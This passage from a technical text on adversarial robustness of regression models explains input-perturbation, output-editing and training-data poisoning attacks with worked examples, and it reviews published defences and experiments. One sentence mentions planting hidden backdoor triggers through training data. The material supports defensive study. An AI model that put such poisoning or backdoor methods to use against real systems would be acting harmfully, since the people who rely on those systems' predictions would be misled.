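With several outputs, the attacker chooses a whole vector of targets. Kortmann and Cramer want a factory to buy electricity when it is expensive, so they mirror the forecast around its daily mean $\mu$ and triple the swings:

$$\hat y=\mu-3\,(T(x)-\mu).$$

If the mean is 80 euros and the forecast for the early evening is 100, the target for that hour is 20. The attack then takes sign steps that reduce the squared distance between the forecast and the target $\hat y$. The factor of three has no effect on the first step, because it increases the difference between forecast and target without changing its direction. It matters in later steps, after the forecast has moved, because with a nearer target some hours would already contribute less to the gradient.

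### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker without the weights can still send inputs to the network and read its outputs. This is enough to estimate the derivatives by finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{T(x+h\,u_i)-T(x)}{h},$$

where $u_i$ is the vector with a 1 for input $i$ and zeros elsewhere. One query at $x$ and one for each input give the whole gradient. If the network has several outputs, the same queries give the whole Jacobian, because each query returns every output. The ten continuous inputs of the flight network need 11 queries per step, which is practical. The body-mass-index network would need 154,588.

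The attacker can save queries by changing all inputs at once along a random vector $v$ of signs. The difference in output, divided by $h$, estimates $g\cdot v$, and the average of $(g\cdot v)\,v$ over many random vectors approaches $g$. With few vectors the estimate is noisy, but an iterative attack can use a rough direction at every step.

The choice of $h$ is a compromise. A tiny $h$ usually produces no visible change in the estimate if the flight system reports it in whole minutes, while a large $h$ averages over a stretch where the slope may change. This averaging is sometimes useful. In the flat-region example, $h=0.01$ gives a slope of zero, like the exact derivative, but $h=0.1$ gives a slope of 5 and reveals the right direction.

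Evolutionary search needs no derivatives. The attacker starts with a population of random perturbations and runs the network on each one. In differential evolution, a common version, the attacker picks three members $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the population at random and forms a new candidate $a+s(b-c)$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. The attacker projects the candidate back into the budget, mixes some of its entries into an existing member, and keeps the result if it moves the output further. The method also works with rounded outputs and can be adapted to categorical inputs. The number of queries tends to grow quickly with the number of inputs, so the method suits small searches, such as a one-pixel attack, where the only unknowns are the pixel's position and new colour.

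Random search is simpler still. Croce and Hein adapt Square Attack, which changes a random square of the picture, projects the result back into the budget and keeps it only if the loss increases. With 5,000 queries, it was usually weaker than their gradient attack. Their own most robust classifier had an accuracy of 71.8% under the random search and 61.3% under the gradient attack.

The order reversed for a classifier whose design makes its gradients misleading. One gradient-based attack lowered its accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.9%, while Croce and Hein's own gradient attack lowered it to 41.4% and the random search to 20.2%. An engineer who ran only the weakest of these attacks would have thought the classifier nearly immune. The same could happen with a regression network, so at least one attack that doesn't use gradients is worth running, even when the weights are available.

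Query-only (black-box) attacks are common for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* lists 61 attacks, of which 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. But 58 of the 61 target classification, which the paper attributes to regression data sets being scarcer and attacks on regression being less common in practice. Adapting a classification attack to regression mostly means replacing its objective, but the evaluation also has to change because there is no label to flip.

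### How much do the extra steps gain?

Balda and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on three networks that output images. Two were autoencoders, one for handwritten digits (96% compression) and one for CIFAR-10 pictures (50%). The third added colour to black-and-white photos. One attack, called "quadratic", finds the worst perturbation for the Jacobian at $x$ in a single step, exactly for l2 and with the greedy rule for l-infinity. The other, called "linear", follows the gradient of the squared error in one or more steps. For comparison, they added random noise of the same size.

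The measure of attack strength was the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the output, averaged over 20 random pictures. This is the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared error, expressed in decibels. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the mean squared error.

Iteration made the largest difference for the colouring network, where it lowered the ratio by more than 10 decibels. The typical pixel error therefore more than tripled, although the attacked photo looked almost identical to the original. Extra steps helped less on the digit autoencoder, where the one-step quadratic attack was competitive with the iterative ones. The autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but not the noise from the quadratic l-infinity attack. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder resisted single-pixel attacks, but an attack on 100 pixels, just under a tenth of the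 picture, damaged its output considerably more than random changes to 100 pixels did.

These experiments used one network per task and 20 pictures for each, so they show that iteration can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. The quadratic attack's good result suggests that part of the gain from iteration is unrelated to curvature, because extra steps also correct the poor direction of a single gradient taken at a random point.

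Yu and colleagues report errors for one-step and five-step attacks on a network that predicts age from face photos, but the errors are not directly comparable because the stated budgets differ. Depending on how the network was trained, the typical error was 10.8 to 12.2 years under the one-step attack, with a budget of 1/255, and 12.1 to 13.2 years under the five-step attack, with a budget of 0.3. A budget 76 times as large should raise the error by far more than a year or so, which suggests that the two budgets may not be on the same scale.

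More steps seem to help only slightly on small tabular networks. Gupta and colleagues remark that further optimisation improved their l2 attack only marginally, and Nguyen and Raff found similar errors from one-step and ten-step attacks on most of their data sets. The red wine network is a likely exception because it seems to be more nonlinear. Ten extra gradient computations take very little compute on networks of this size, so an engineer has little reason to omit them.

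## What if the attacker changes the outputs themselves?

An attacker who perturbs outputs directly changes either predictions the network has already made or the targets for training a later model. Edited targets cause harm only through the learning algorithm.

### Edits after the network has run

Suppose that a network has estimated the arrival times of four flights, and that its errors (estimate minus recorded arrival) are 6, −3, 2 and 0 minutes. Write $b$ for this vector of errors and $d$ for the attacker's edits to the estimates. The sum of squared errors becomes

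$$\|b+d\|_2^2=\|b\|_2^2+2\,b\cdot d+\|d\|_2^2 .$$

Under an l2 budget, the best edit to the outputs is $d=\varepsilon b/\|b\|_2$, where $b$ is the error vector. This edit makes both $b\cdot d$ and $\|d\|_2$ as large as possible, and it lengthens the error vector by $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change each estimate by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the best edit increases the size of every error by $\varepsilon$.

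An l1 budget forces a choice. The sum of squares is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of the l1 ball, where the whole budget goes to one estimate. Spending it on error $b_k$ adds $2\varepsilon|b_k|+\varepsilon^2$, so the attacker picks the largest error. With a budget of one minute:

| Budget | Errors after the edit | Sum of squared errors | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (6, −3, 2, 0) | 49 | $\lVert b\rVert_2^2$ |
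| l1 | (7, −3, 2, 0) | 62 | $\lVert b\rVert_2^2+2\varepsilon\lVert b\rVert_\infty+\varepsilon^2$ |
| l2 | (6.86, −3.43, 2.29, 0) | 64 | $(\lVert b\rVert_2+\varepsilon)^2$ |
| l-infinity | (7, −4, 3, 1) | 75 | $\lVert b\rVert_2^2+2\varepsilon\lVert b\rVert_1+K\varepsilon^2$ |

Here $K$ is the number of edited values. The error vector has the same role as the gradient in an input attack, and the middle term again contains the dual norm. But these formulas are exact for any budget, because an edit of one minute changes the estimate by exactly one minute.

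When an attacker changes the outputs directly, the network's sensitivity to its inputs doesn't affect the damage. Two networks with the same errors suffer the same damage, even if one has steep gradients and the other outputs a constant. Training a network to resist input attacks doesn't protect its outputs after they leave it. Protecting them requires ordinary security measures, such as a digital signature on every estimate.

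The best attack depends on the error metric. If the attacker wants to increase the sum of absolute errors instead, the l2 attack changes each of the four estimates by half a minute, which raises the total from 11 to 13. The l1 attack raises it to 12 however the attacker divides the budget among the estimates, as long as every change makes an error larger.

Raising a prediction by one minute has the same effect on the error as lowering its recorded target by one minute. But a false prediction can mislead the control room, while a false target in the test records only makes the network look worse than it is.

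An attacker might also want a poor network to look good. Under an l1 budget, the best way to reduce the sum of squares is to cut the largest error until it ties with the next one, then cut both together. If the attacker can change the outputs by a total of four minutes, the errors become 2.5, −2.5, 2 and 0, and the sum of squares falls from 49 to 16.5.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the errors, which is realistic for an archive but not for a live estimate.

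### Training targets and the mean

The simplest model that learns from targets predicts their mean. If $n$ past flights were late by $y_1,\dots,y_n$ minutes, the prediction for the next flight is

$$\frac{y_1+\dots+y_n}{n}=h\cdot y,\qquad h=\Big(\frac1n,\dots,\frac1n\Big).$$

An edit $d$ to the targets shifts this prediction by $h\cdot d$. This has the same form as the one-output input attack, so the worst shift is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $h$:

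| Budget on the targets | Worst shift | With 100 targets and a budget of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | $\varepsilon/n$ | 0.1 minutes |
| l2 | $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ | 1 minute |
| l-infinity | $\varepsilon$ | 10 minutes |

Suppose an attacker can change 100 targets, measured in minutes, with a limit of ten minutes. Under l1, the limit applies to the total change across all targets, so their mean can move by at most 0.1 minutes. Under l-infinity, the limit applies to each target separately, so the attacker can raise every target, and therefore the mean, by ten minutes. More data reduces the effect on the mean when the total change is fixed, but not when the attacker can shift every record.

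Using the median instead of the mean limits the effect of changing a single target. With an odd number of targets, the median moves no further than a neighbouring value, however large the change. For small changes, though, the median can be worse than the mean. If the targets are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, raising the 3 to 3.5 moves the median by 0.5 and the mean by only 0.1. Under an l-infinity budget, an attacker can shift either one by the full $\varepsilon$.

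*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) builds defences around the median. These defences guaranteed the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% was corrupted.

### Least squares and kernel ridge regression

Many other predictors are linear in the targets. Least squares, with the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, predicts $h\cdot y$ with $h=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$. Kernel ridge regression uses the weights $h=(S+\lambda I)^{-1}s$, where $S$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, $s$ holds their similarities to the new input, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. In both cases, $h$ doesn't depend on the targets, so the worst shift is exactly $\varepsilon\|h\|_{p^*}$ for any budget.

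For example, if we fit a straight line to five targets recorded at $-2,-1,0,1$ and $2$, the target at $x_i$ has weight $0.2+0.1\,x\,x_i$ in the prediction at $x$.

| Prediction at | Weights $h$ | Shift under l1 | Shift under l2 | Shift under l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2ε | 0.45ε | ε |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.6ε | 0.77ε | 1.4ε |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1) | ε | 1.34ε | 2.6ε |

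In the middle of the data, the line's prediction is no more vulnerable than the mean. Beyond the data, the line can amplify the attack, because lowering the targets at one end and raising them at the other tilts it.

An attack on one prediction also changes others. To raise the prediction at 2 under an l1 budget, the attacker raises the last target by $\varepsilon$. This also raises the prediction at 4 by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the one at −2 by $0.2\varepsilon$. To move many predictions at once, the attacker stacks their weight vectors into a matrix and uses the same operator norms as for networks with several outputs.

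### Hiding a warming trend

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) describes an attack on the conclusion drawn from a regression rather than on a prediction. The regression uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares gives a slope of about −0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. The fictitious attacker wants to flatten the line by changing only the recorded numbers of frozen days.

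A slope is also linear in the targets, with weights proportional to each year's distance from 1950. The smallest l2 edit therefore changes each year in proportion to this distance, by about −5 days in 1900 and +5 days in 2000. The smallest l1 edit changes only the last year. To make the slope exactly −0.1, that year's figure would have to increase by about 172 frozen days. Lowering the 1900 figure by 172 would have the same effect on the slope, but would make the number of frozen days negative.

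Mei and Zhu don't solve the l-infinity case, but by the same reasoning the attacker would subtract about 3.4 days from every record before 1950 and add 3.4 days to every record after. Someone who looks for extreme values would notice the l1 edit immediately and probably miss the other two. Mei and Zhu suggest using the predicted attack to decide which records an analyst should examine first. That works well for the l1 attack, but the l-infinity attack changes a hundred records by the same small amount, so it gives no reason to examine one before another.

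### One added record, solved exactly

An attacker may also be able to add a new record and choose both its inputs and its target. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Linear Regression*, solve this case exactly for an attacker who wants to change one coefficient of a least-squares model. The attacker's "energy budget" limits the l2 norm of the whole record, so that $\|(x_0,y_0)\|_2\le\varepsilon$.

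With $A=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$ and original coefficients $\beta$, adding the record changes the coefficients by

$$\frac{A x_0\,(y_0-x_0\cdot\beta)}{1+x_0\cdot A x_0}.$$

The factor in brackets is the new record's error under the old model. A record that fits the old line perfectly doesn't change the model, however extreme its inputs are, and neither does a record with a huge error but inputs of zero. The attacker therefore has to divide the budget between unusual inputs and a wrong target. The problem isn't convex, but Li and colleagues reduce it to finding an eigenvector of a matrix and obtain the best record in closed form.

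Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, a longer version of the work, also give a formula for $A=I$. The largest possible increase in coefficient $i$ is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1+\varepsilon^2)}\Big(\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+\|\beta\|_2^2}-\beta_i\Big).$$

If all coefficients start at zero and the budget is 1, the best record to add has 0.58 in the chosen input and 0.82 in the target, and it raises the coefficient to 0.35. For small budgets the effect grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, because it depends on the product of an input and an error, whereas the effect of editing existing targets is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

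The paper justifies $A=I$ by assuming a large sample with independent, standardised inputs. The assumption gives $A=I$ only if standardising means scaling each column of $X$ to length 1. With the usual scaling to a variance of 1, $A$ is close to $I/n$, and the same attack on 1,000 records raises the coefficient by only about 0.0005.

The scale also affects how to read the experiment on the Istanbul Stock Exchange, where a model predicts the exchange's returns from seven international indices. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, adding one record to the original 536 changed the chosen coefficient greatly, and far more than the best of 10,000 random records did. The experiment probably used raw returns, since a record that small could hardly have changed the coefficient if the data were standardised. A budget of 0.2 would then allow a day on which one index moved by 20%, which an analyst would notice.

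### Attacking through a network's training

A neural network's predictions aren't linear in its training targets. The attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\|d\|_p\le\varepsilon} F(w^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w^*\text{ minimises } L(w,\;y+d),$$

where $w$ are the weights, $L$ is the training loss and $F$ measures the damage, for instance the error on clean test data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes this two-level problem as challenging to solve. Every candidate edit has its own trained network, so even testing one exactly means training again.

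Mei and Zhu avoid retraining for each candidate by using the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the trained weights. If a target changes slightly, the weights have to move so that the gradient stays zero. For squared error, this gives each training target a weight in the prediction at $x$:

$$h_i=g(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g(x_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(T(x_i)-y_i)^2$. In linear regression, this is exactly the least-squares $h$. In a network, it holds only for small edits, and only if $H$ has an inverse. Mei and Zhu require a convex loss, which a network generally doesn't have. Inverting $H$ is also expensive, since a network with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives.

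The alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself. Each training step is a formula that turns the old weights and the targets into new weights, so backpropagation can follow the chain of steps in reverse. For example, suppose a model learns the mean by gradient descent, starting at zero with a step size of $\alpha$. Each step moves the prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining distance from the mean, so after $m$ steps the effect of each target on the prediction is

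$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^m}{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 30 steps, this is 96% of the exact value, $1/n$. The result describes the model that the training run produces, so it accounts for training having stopped early.

A third approach approximates the network by a kernel method. The weights of a very wide network change so little during training that its output is nearly linear in them. Its predictions then follow kernel regression with a measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel, and the attacker again has a closed form for $h$. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) uses this kernel to plant hidden triggers through the training data. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so an attack that is optimal for the kernel may not be optimal for the real network.

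Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid these approximations by writing the edits, every training step and the attacker's goal as a single optimisation problem. They tested the method on linear models because the computation grows quickly. One model, trained on 320 records, predicted the progression of diabetes. The attacker could change up to 50 targets by up to 0.5 each and aimed to keep the loss high throughout training. The optimal edits made the loss oscillate instead of settling. In linear regression, the targets don't affect whether gradient descent on the full data converges, so the oscillation probably comes from batches whose edited targets pull the model in different directions. The result applies to one set of starting weights and one order of the records.

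This attacker can edit at most $k$ records, changing each output by at most $\epsilon$. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of budget for neural networks. For a predictor of the form $h\cdot y$, the largest possible shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest $|h_i|$. If the attacker can edit 50 of 320 targets by up to 0.5 each, the mean can move by at most 0.08.

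Some theory exists for networks when the attacker can change every target. Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, allow any share of the targets to shift by up to a fixed amount. They prove that their algorithm still recovers the true weights to within an error proportional to that amount, and that this bound is nearly the best possible when every target is attacked. This matches the result for the mean under an l-infinity budget. The proof covers a special class of two-layer networks, assumes that a network of the same form produced the true targets, and uses a training rule other than gradient descent.

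### Poisoning experiments on real data

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) measures how much poisoning harms regression models in practice. The attacker replaces up to 45% of the training records and chooses the inputs and targets of the replacements, within the valid range of each variable. The attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and balances the damage against the risk of detection.

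They attacked linear regression on four data sets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. On the first two, they also attacked neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. They describe this as the first study of optimal attacks that raise a regression network's error in general. They computed the attacks by differentiating through training runs of 30 to 100 steps and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

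The attacks that ignored detection raised the test error most when there was no defence. More cautious attacks did less damage but still caused significant errors, and existing defences worked poorly against them. In several settings, the defended model was less accurate than the undefended one. Networks were also harder to defend than linear regression. Many of these defences discard the records that fit the model worst. When the poisoned share is large, the model has already shifted towards fitting the poisoned records, so genuine records can look like outliers.

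Part of the harm may come from how the defences were set up. Those that need a preset rejection rate were set to reject 40% of records, even when the attacker had poisoned far fewer, so they also discarded many genuine ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that assesses each record against the model's uncertainty and needs no preset rate. It did better than most of the others when the attacker had poisoned more than about 20% to 30% of the records.

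These experiments don't show how much damage edited targets would do alone, because the attacker changes inputs and targets together. The largest share of poisoned data they test is also high. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend this by pointing out that sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort.

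### Access, reach and the choice of norm

The three kinds of attack need access at different places:

| | Changed input | Edited output or record | Edited training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the input before the network runs | the output or archive afterwards | the training data before training |
| Knowledge needed for the worst case | gradients, or many queries | the current errors, but not the network | the training data and the training method |
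| Predictions affected | those with changed inputs | only the edited ones | potentially all, until someone retrains on clean data |

An attacker may find it easier to get access to the training data than to the deployed system. In a medical example from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker who controls a few devices can submit false measurements, and a model trained on them may then serve many patients. But the attacker has to act before training, and the other records dilute a small edit. An edit to a finished prediction takes effect immediately and in full, but only on that prediction.

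The suitable norm depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can alter only a few records, the natural constraint limits both the number of records changed and the size of each change, and an l1 budget is the closest of the three norms. An l-infinity budget suits a compromised clock that records every arrival slightly late, or an intruder who keeps each edit small enough that nobody checks it. The l2 budget is again useful mainly for its convenient formulas, and an l2 attack on the targets usually changes nearly every record, some by much more than others.

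## How does attack strength change with the budget and the norm?

If a network is linear over all perturbations within the budget, the strongest attack changes the output by $\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$, so doubling the budget doubles the change. With several outputs, the operator norm of the Jacobian replaces the dual norm, and the change is still proportional to $\varepsilon$. For a ReLU network, this proportionality is exact until the budget is large enough for some perturbation to switch a hidden unit on or off. Beyond that point, the change can grow faster or slower.

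### Where proportional growth stops

The four-input network with the extra hidden unit shows the faster kind. Its gradient is $g=(4,-2,2,-1)$ while the extra unit is off and $g'=(12,2,2,-1)$ while it is on. The change in its output is the larger of the two linear functions $g\cdot e$ and $g'\cdot e-0.2$, so the strongest attack is the better of two closed forms:

$$\max\big(\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*},\;\varepsilon\|g'\|_{p^*}-0.2\big).$$

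| Budget | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 2.27 | 3.20 |

Attack strength grows in proportion to the budget until the budget reaches about 0.025. From 0.02 to 0.05, the budget increases by a factor of 2.5, but the l1 attack becomes five times as strong.

A unit that switches off can stop the attack from getting stronger as the budget grows. If an output rises with slope 10 until the input has moved by 0.05 and is flat after that, the strongest attack changes it by 0.5 at any budget of 0.05 or more. The strongest attack never gets weaker as the budget grows, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. A single-step attack can get weaker, because it always uses the full budget and may overshoot a peak in the output.

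Roth and colleagues measured how far image classifiers depart from their linear approximation as the perturbation grows. They took the measurements at the last hidden layer, whose values are real numbers like a regression network's outputs. Networks trained on attacked images stayed close to linear up to the budget used in training, even in the direction of the attack. An ordinarily trained network departed much further, and its largest singular value rose as the input moved away from the original image. An attacker on such a network can therefore gain more from the second half of the budget than from the first.

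The growth also depends on the error metric. If an attack pushes every prediction further from its target, the mean absolute error starts at the clean error and rises in a straight line for as long as the network is linear. Mean squared error curves upwards instead. For a prediction that is already off by 0.2, a push of 0.5 adds 0.45 to the squared error, while a push of 1.0 adds 1.40, about three times as much. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the mean squared error of a linear regression under attack is always between one and two times

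$$R+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_{p^*}^2,$$

where $R$ is the clean mean squared error and $\beta$ the vector of coefficients. At large budgets it therefore grows with the square of $\varepsilon$.

### Equal budgets favour l-infinity

At the same $\varepsilon$, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. An attacker with an l-infinity budget can use every perturbation that the other two budgets allow, so the strongest l-infinity attack is never weaker than the others. This holds for any network, as long as the output norm stays the same.

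For the linear approximation, the gap between the norms has limits:

$$\|g\|_\infty\le\|g\|_2\le\|g\|_1\le\sqrt n\,\|g\|_2\le n\,\|g\|_\infty ,$$

with $n$ the number of inputs. If only one input has any influence, all three attacks are equally strong. If all inputs have equal influence, the l-infinity attack is $\sqrt n$ times as strong as the l2 attack and $n$ times as strong as the l1 attack. The ratio between two measured attacks therefore says something about how the network spreads its sensitivity over its inputs.

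The order does not always hold when the output norm changes together with the input norm. For the network with two inputs and two outputs, the attack reaches 5 when both norms are l1, 3.83 when both are l2, and 5 when both are l-infinity. The l1 output norm adds up the changes in both outputs, which can make up for the smaller l1 input ball.

### Four tabular networks under attack

Gupta and colleagues measured attacks at two budgets on each of four data sets. These were the flight data, with about 3.7 million records; 9,568 hourly records from a power plant; 1,599 red wines with quality scores from 0 to 10; and 4,177 abalones, shellfish whose age the network estimates from body measurements. All the networks are fully connected with ReLU units. The power plant network has hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, the wine network has hidden layers of 100, 100, 100 and 10 units, and the abalone network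 has four layers of 256.

For comparison, they also perturbed the inputs at random, with Gaussian, uniform and binary noise, and rescaled the noise to meet the same budget as the attack. Binary noise moves every input by the same amount, up or down at random. With an l2 budget, the results were:

| Data set | Budget | Clean error | Error under attack | Output change, attack | Output change, random noise |
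|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.0103 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 to 0.0014 |
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0142 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 to 0.0027 |
| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Abalone | 0.1 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0118 | 0.0026 to 0.0027 |
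| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 | 0.0051 to 0.0054 |

Doubling the budget almost exactly doubled the attack's effect on the power plant and abalone networks and multiplied it by 2.03 on the flight network, so these networks are close to linear over the distances tested. For the wine network the factor was only 1.75, and rounding can't explain the gap.

The gradient at the original wine record is probably a poor guide at a distance of 0.2, so the one-step attack uses a bad direction. If the output had simply levelled off instead, random noise should have lost strength too, but its effect on the wine data roughly doubled while the attack's did not.

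Random noise also barely changes the average error, because it makes some predictions worse and others better. Histograms of the change in error show both effects. Gupta and colleagues report that their attack, in contrast, doesn't reduce errors.

### The flight network in three norms

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on the flight data with l1 and l-infinity budgets:

| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
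|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, budget 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0118 | 0.0220 |
| Output change, budget 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0240 | 0.0450 |
| Error against target, budget 0.1 | 0.0185 | 0.0209 | 0.0311 |
| Error against target, budget 0.2 | 0.0281 | 0.0325 | 0.0525 |

For the same budget, the l-infinity attack is the strongest, followed by l2 and then l1, because the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. At the larger budget, the l-infinity attack moves the average estimate by nearly five times the network's error on clean inputs.

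The output norm changed along with the input norm, but this makes no difference here because the network has only one output. As expected, the clean error is 0.0092 in all three norms. With several outputs, the l1 norm of an error would be larger than its l-infinity norm whenever more than one output was wrong.

The ratios between the attack strengths reflect how the network's gradient is distributed across the inputs. In the linear approximation, the l1 attack depends on the gradient's largest entry and the l2 attack on its length, so on average the largest entry is 0.0095/0.0118, or about 80%, of the length. A single input therefore accounts for roughly 65% of the squared length. The l-infinity attack is 1.86 times as strong as the l2 attack, which is about the ratio that three or four equally important inputs would give, compared with 3.74 for fourteen. These are ratios of averages over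 the test set, and the dominant input may differ between flights.

### Predicting the effect of random noise

The linear approximation also predicts how much random noise should move the output. The predictions below do not appear in the study. They are calculated only from the strength of the l2 attack at a budget of 0.1 (0.0118) and the number of inputs (14).

Start with Gaussian noise under an l2 budget. Rescaled to length $\varepsilon$, it points in a uniformly random direction. Turn the coordinate axes so that the gradient lies along one of them. The squares of the 14 coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{14}$. Its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$ times that, as for a bell curve. The noise should therefore move the output by

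$$0.0118\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{14\pi}}\approx0.0025 .$$

The exact average for 14 dimensions gives 0.0026, which is the reported value.

Under an l1 budget, begin with 14 independent standard Gaussian draws $z$. The product $g\cdot z$ has an average absolute value of about $0.8\,\|g\|_2$, and the l1 size of $z$ is about $0.8\times14$. Rescaling divides one by the other, so the factor 0.8 cancels:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|_2}{14}=\frac{0.0118}{14}\approx0.00084 .$$

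The reported value is 0.00084.

Binary noise under an l-infinity budget moves every input up or down by the full 0.1. The output changes by $\varepsilon\sum_i\pm g_i$, which has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2=0.0118$. If this change is approximately normal, its average absolute value is $0.8\times0.0118\approx0.0094$, compared with the reported 0.0099.

The same reasoning covers the other combinations. In units of 0.001:

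| Noise | l1, predicted | l1, reported | l2, predicted | l2, reported | l-infinity, predicted | l-infinity, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Uniform | 0.78 | 0.81 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Binary | 0.67 | 0.72 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The predictions for binary noise are all 5% to 7% too low because one input dominates, and a sum with one term much larger than the rest doesn't follow a bell curve. If we assume that the largest gradient entry is 80% of the gradient's length and that only the remaining terms follow a bell curve, the predictions rise to 0.72, 2.7 and 10.1, almost exactly the reported values.

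The other three data sets fit less well. Under an l2 budget, the effect of random noise as a share of the attack's effect depends only on the number of inputs in a linear model, not on the gradient. This makes it a simple check, here at the larger of the two budgets:

| Data set | Inputs | Predicted share | Reported share (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
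| Abalone | 10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Flights | 14 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

(The abalone data have eight inputs, but one is categorical with three values, which the encoding turns into three columns.)

For the wine network, noise has a larger effect relative to the attack than predicted, as one would expect if the attack misses the best direction. The abalone figures are harder to explain, because that network's response to the attack looks perfectly linear, yet noise has only about a quarter of the predicted effect.

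The covariance weighting in the budget is one possible reason. Gupta and colleagues may have drawn the noise in the ordinary coordinates and then shrunk it to fit a budget weighted by the full covariance matrix. If so, strong correlations would make the noise very small, and abalone body measurements are strongly correlated. But flight distance and the initial arrival estimate also rise together, and the flight figures show no such shortfall. The abalone comparison between attack and noise is best treated with caution until someone repeats it.

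### Why random noise is weakest under l1

On the flight data, the attack at a budget of 0.1 is 13 times as strong as binary noise under l1, 4.4 times under l2 and 2.2 times under l-infinity.

Random noise is weaker than an attack because it changes inputs without regard to which direction raises the output, so their effects partly cancel. It also ignores how much each input matters. This second weakness makes no difference under an l-infinity budget, because every input has its own limit and changing an unimportant input leaves just as much room to change an important one. Under an l1 budget, all inputs share one total. The attack moves the most influential input by 0.1, while binary noise moves each of the 14 inputs by only 0.007, and the effects of those changes partly cancel.

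Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. They compare the amount of random noise needed to change the label, with some fixed small probability, with the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The ratio is of the order

$$n^{1/p}\,\frac{\|g\|_{p^*}}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the classifier's weight vector. The formula carries over to a linear regression, since in both cases the question is how far a perturbation moves a linear function. For the flight network it gives 11.3 for l1, 3.7 for l2 and 1.9 for l-infinity. The reported ratios for binary noise are all between 1.1 and 1.2 times these values, which is as close as a formula without its constant can come.

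For l2, the formula reduces to $\sqrt n$, which *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved for linear classifiers. For the other norms, the result depends on the gradient. If the network uses only one of its inputs, binary noise under an l-infinity budget is as strong as the attack, because no effects from other inputs can cancel the effect of the noise on that input. Under l1, the attack on the same network is stronger than the noise by a factor of $n$, the largest possible gap.

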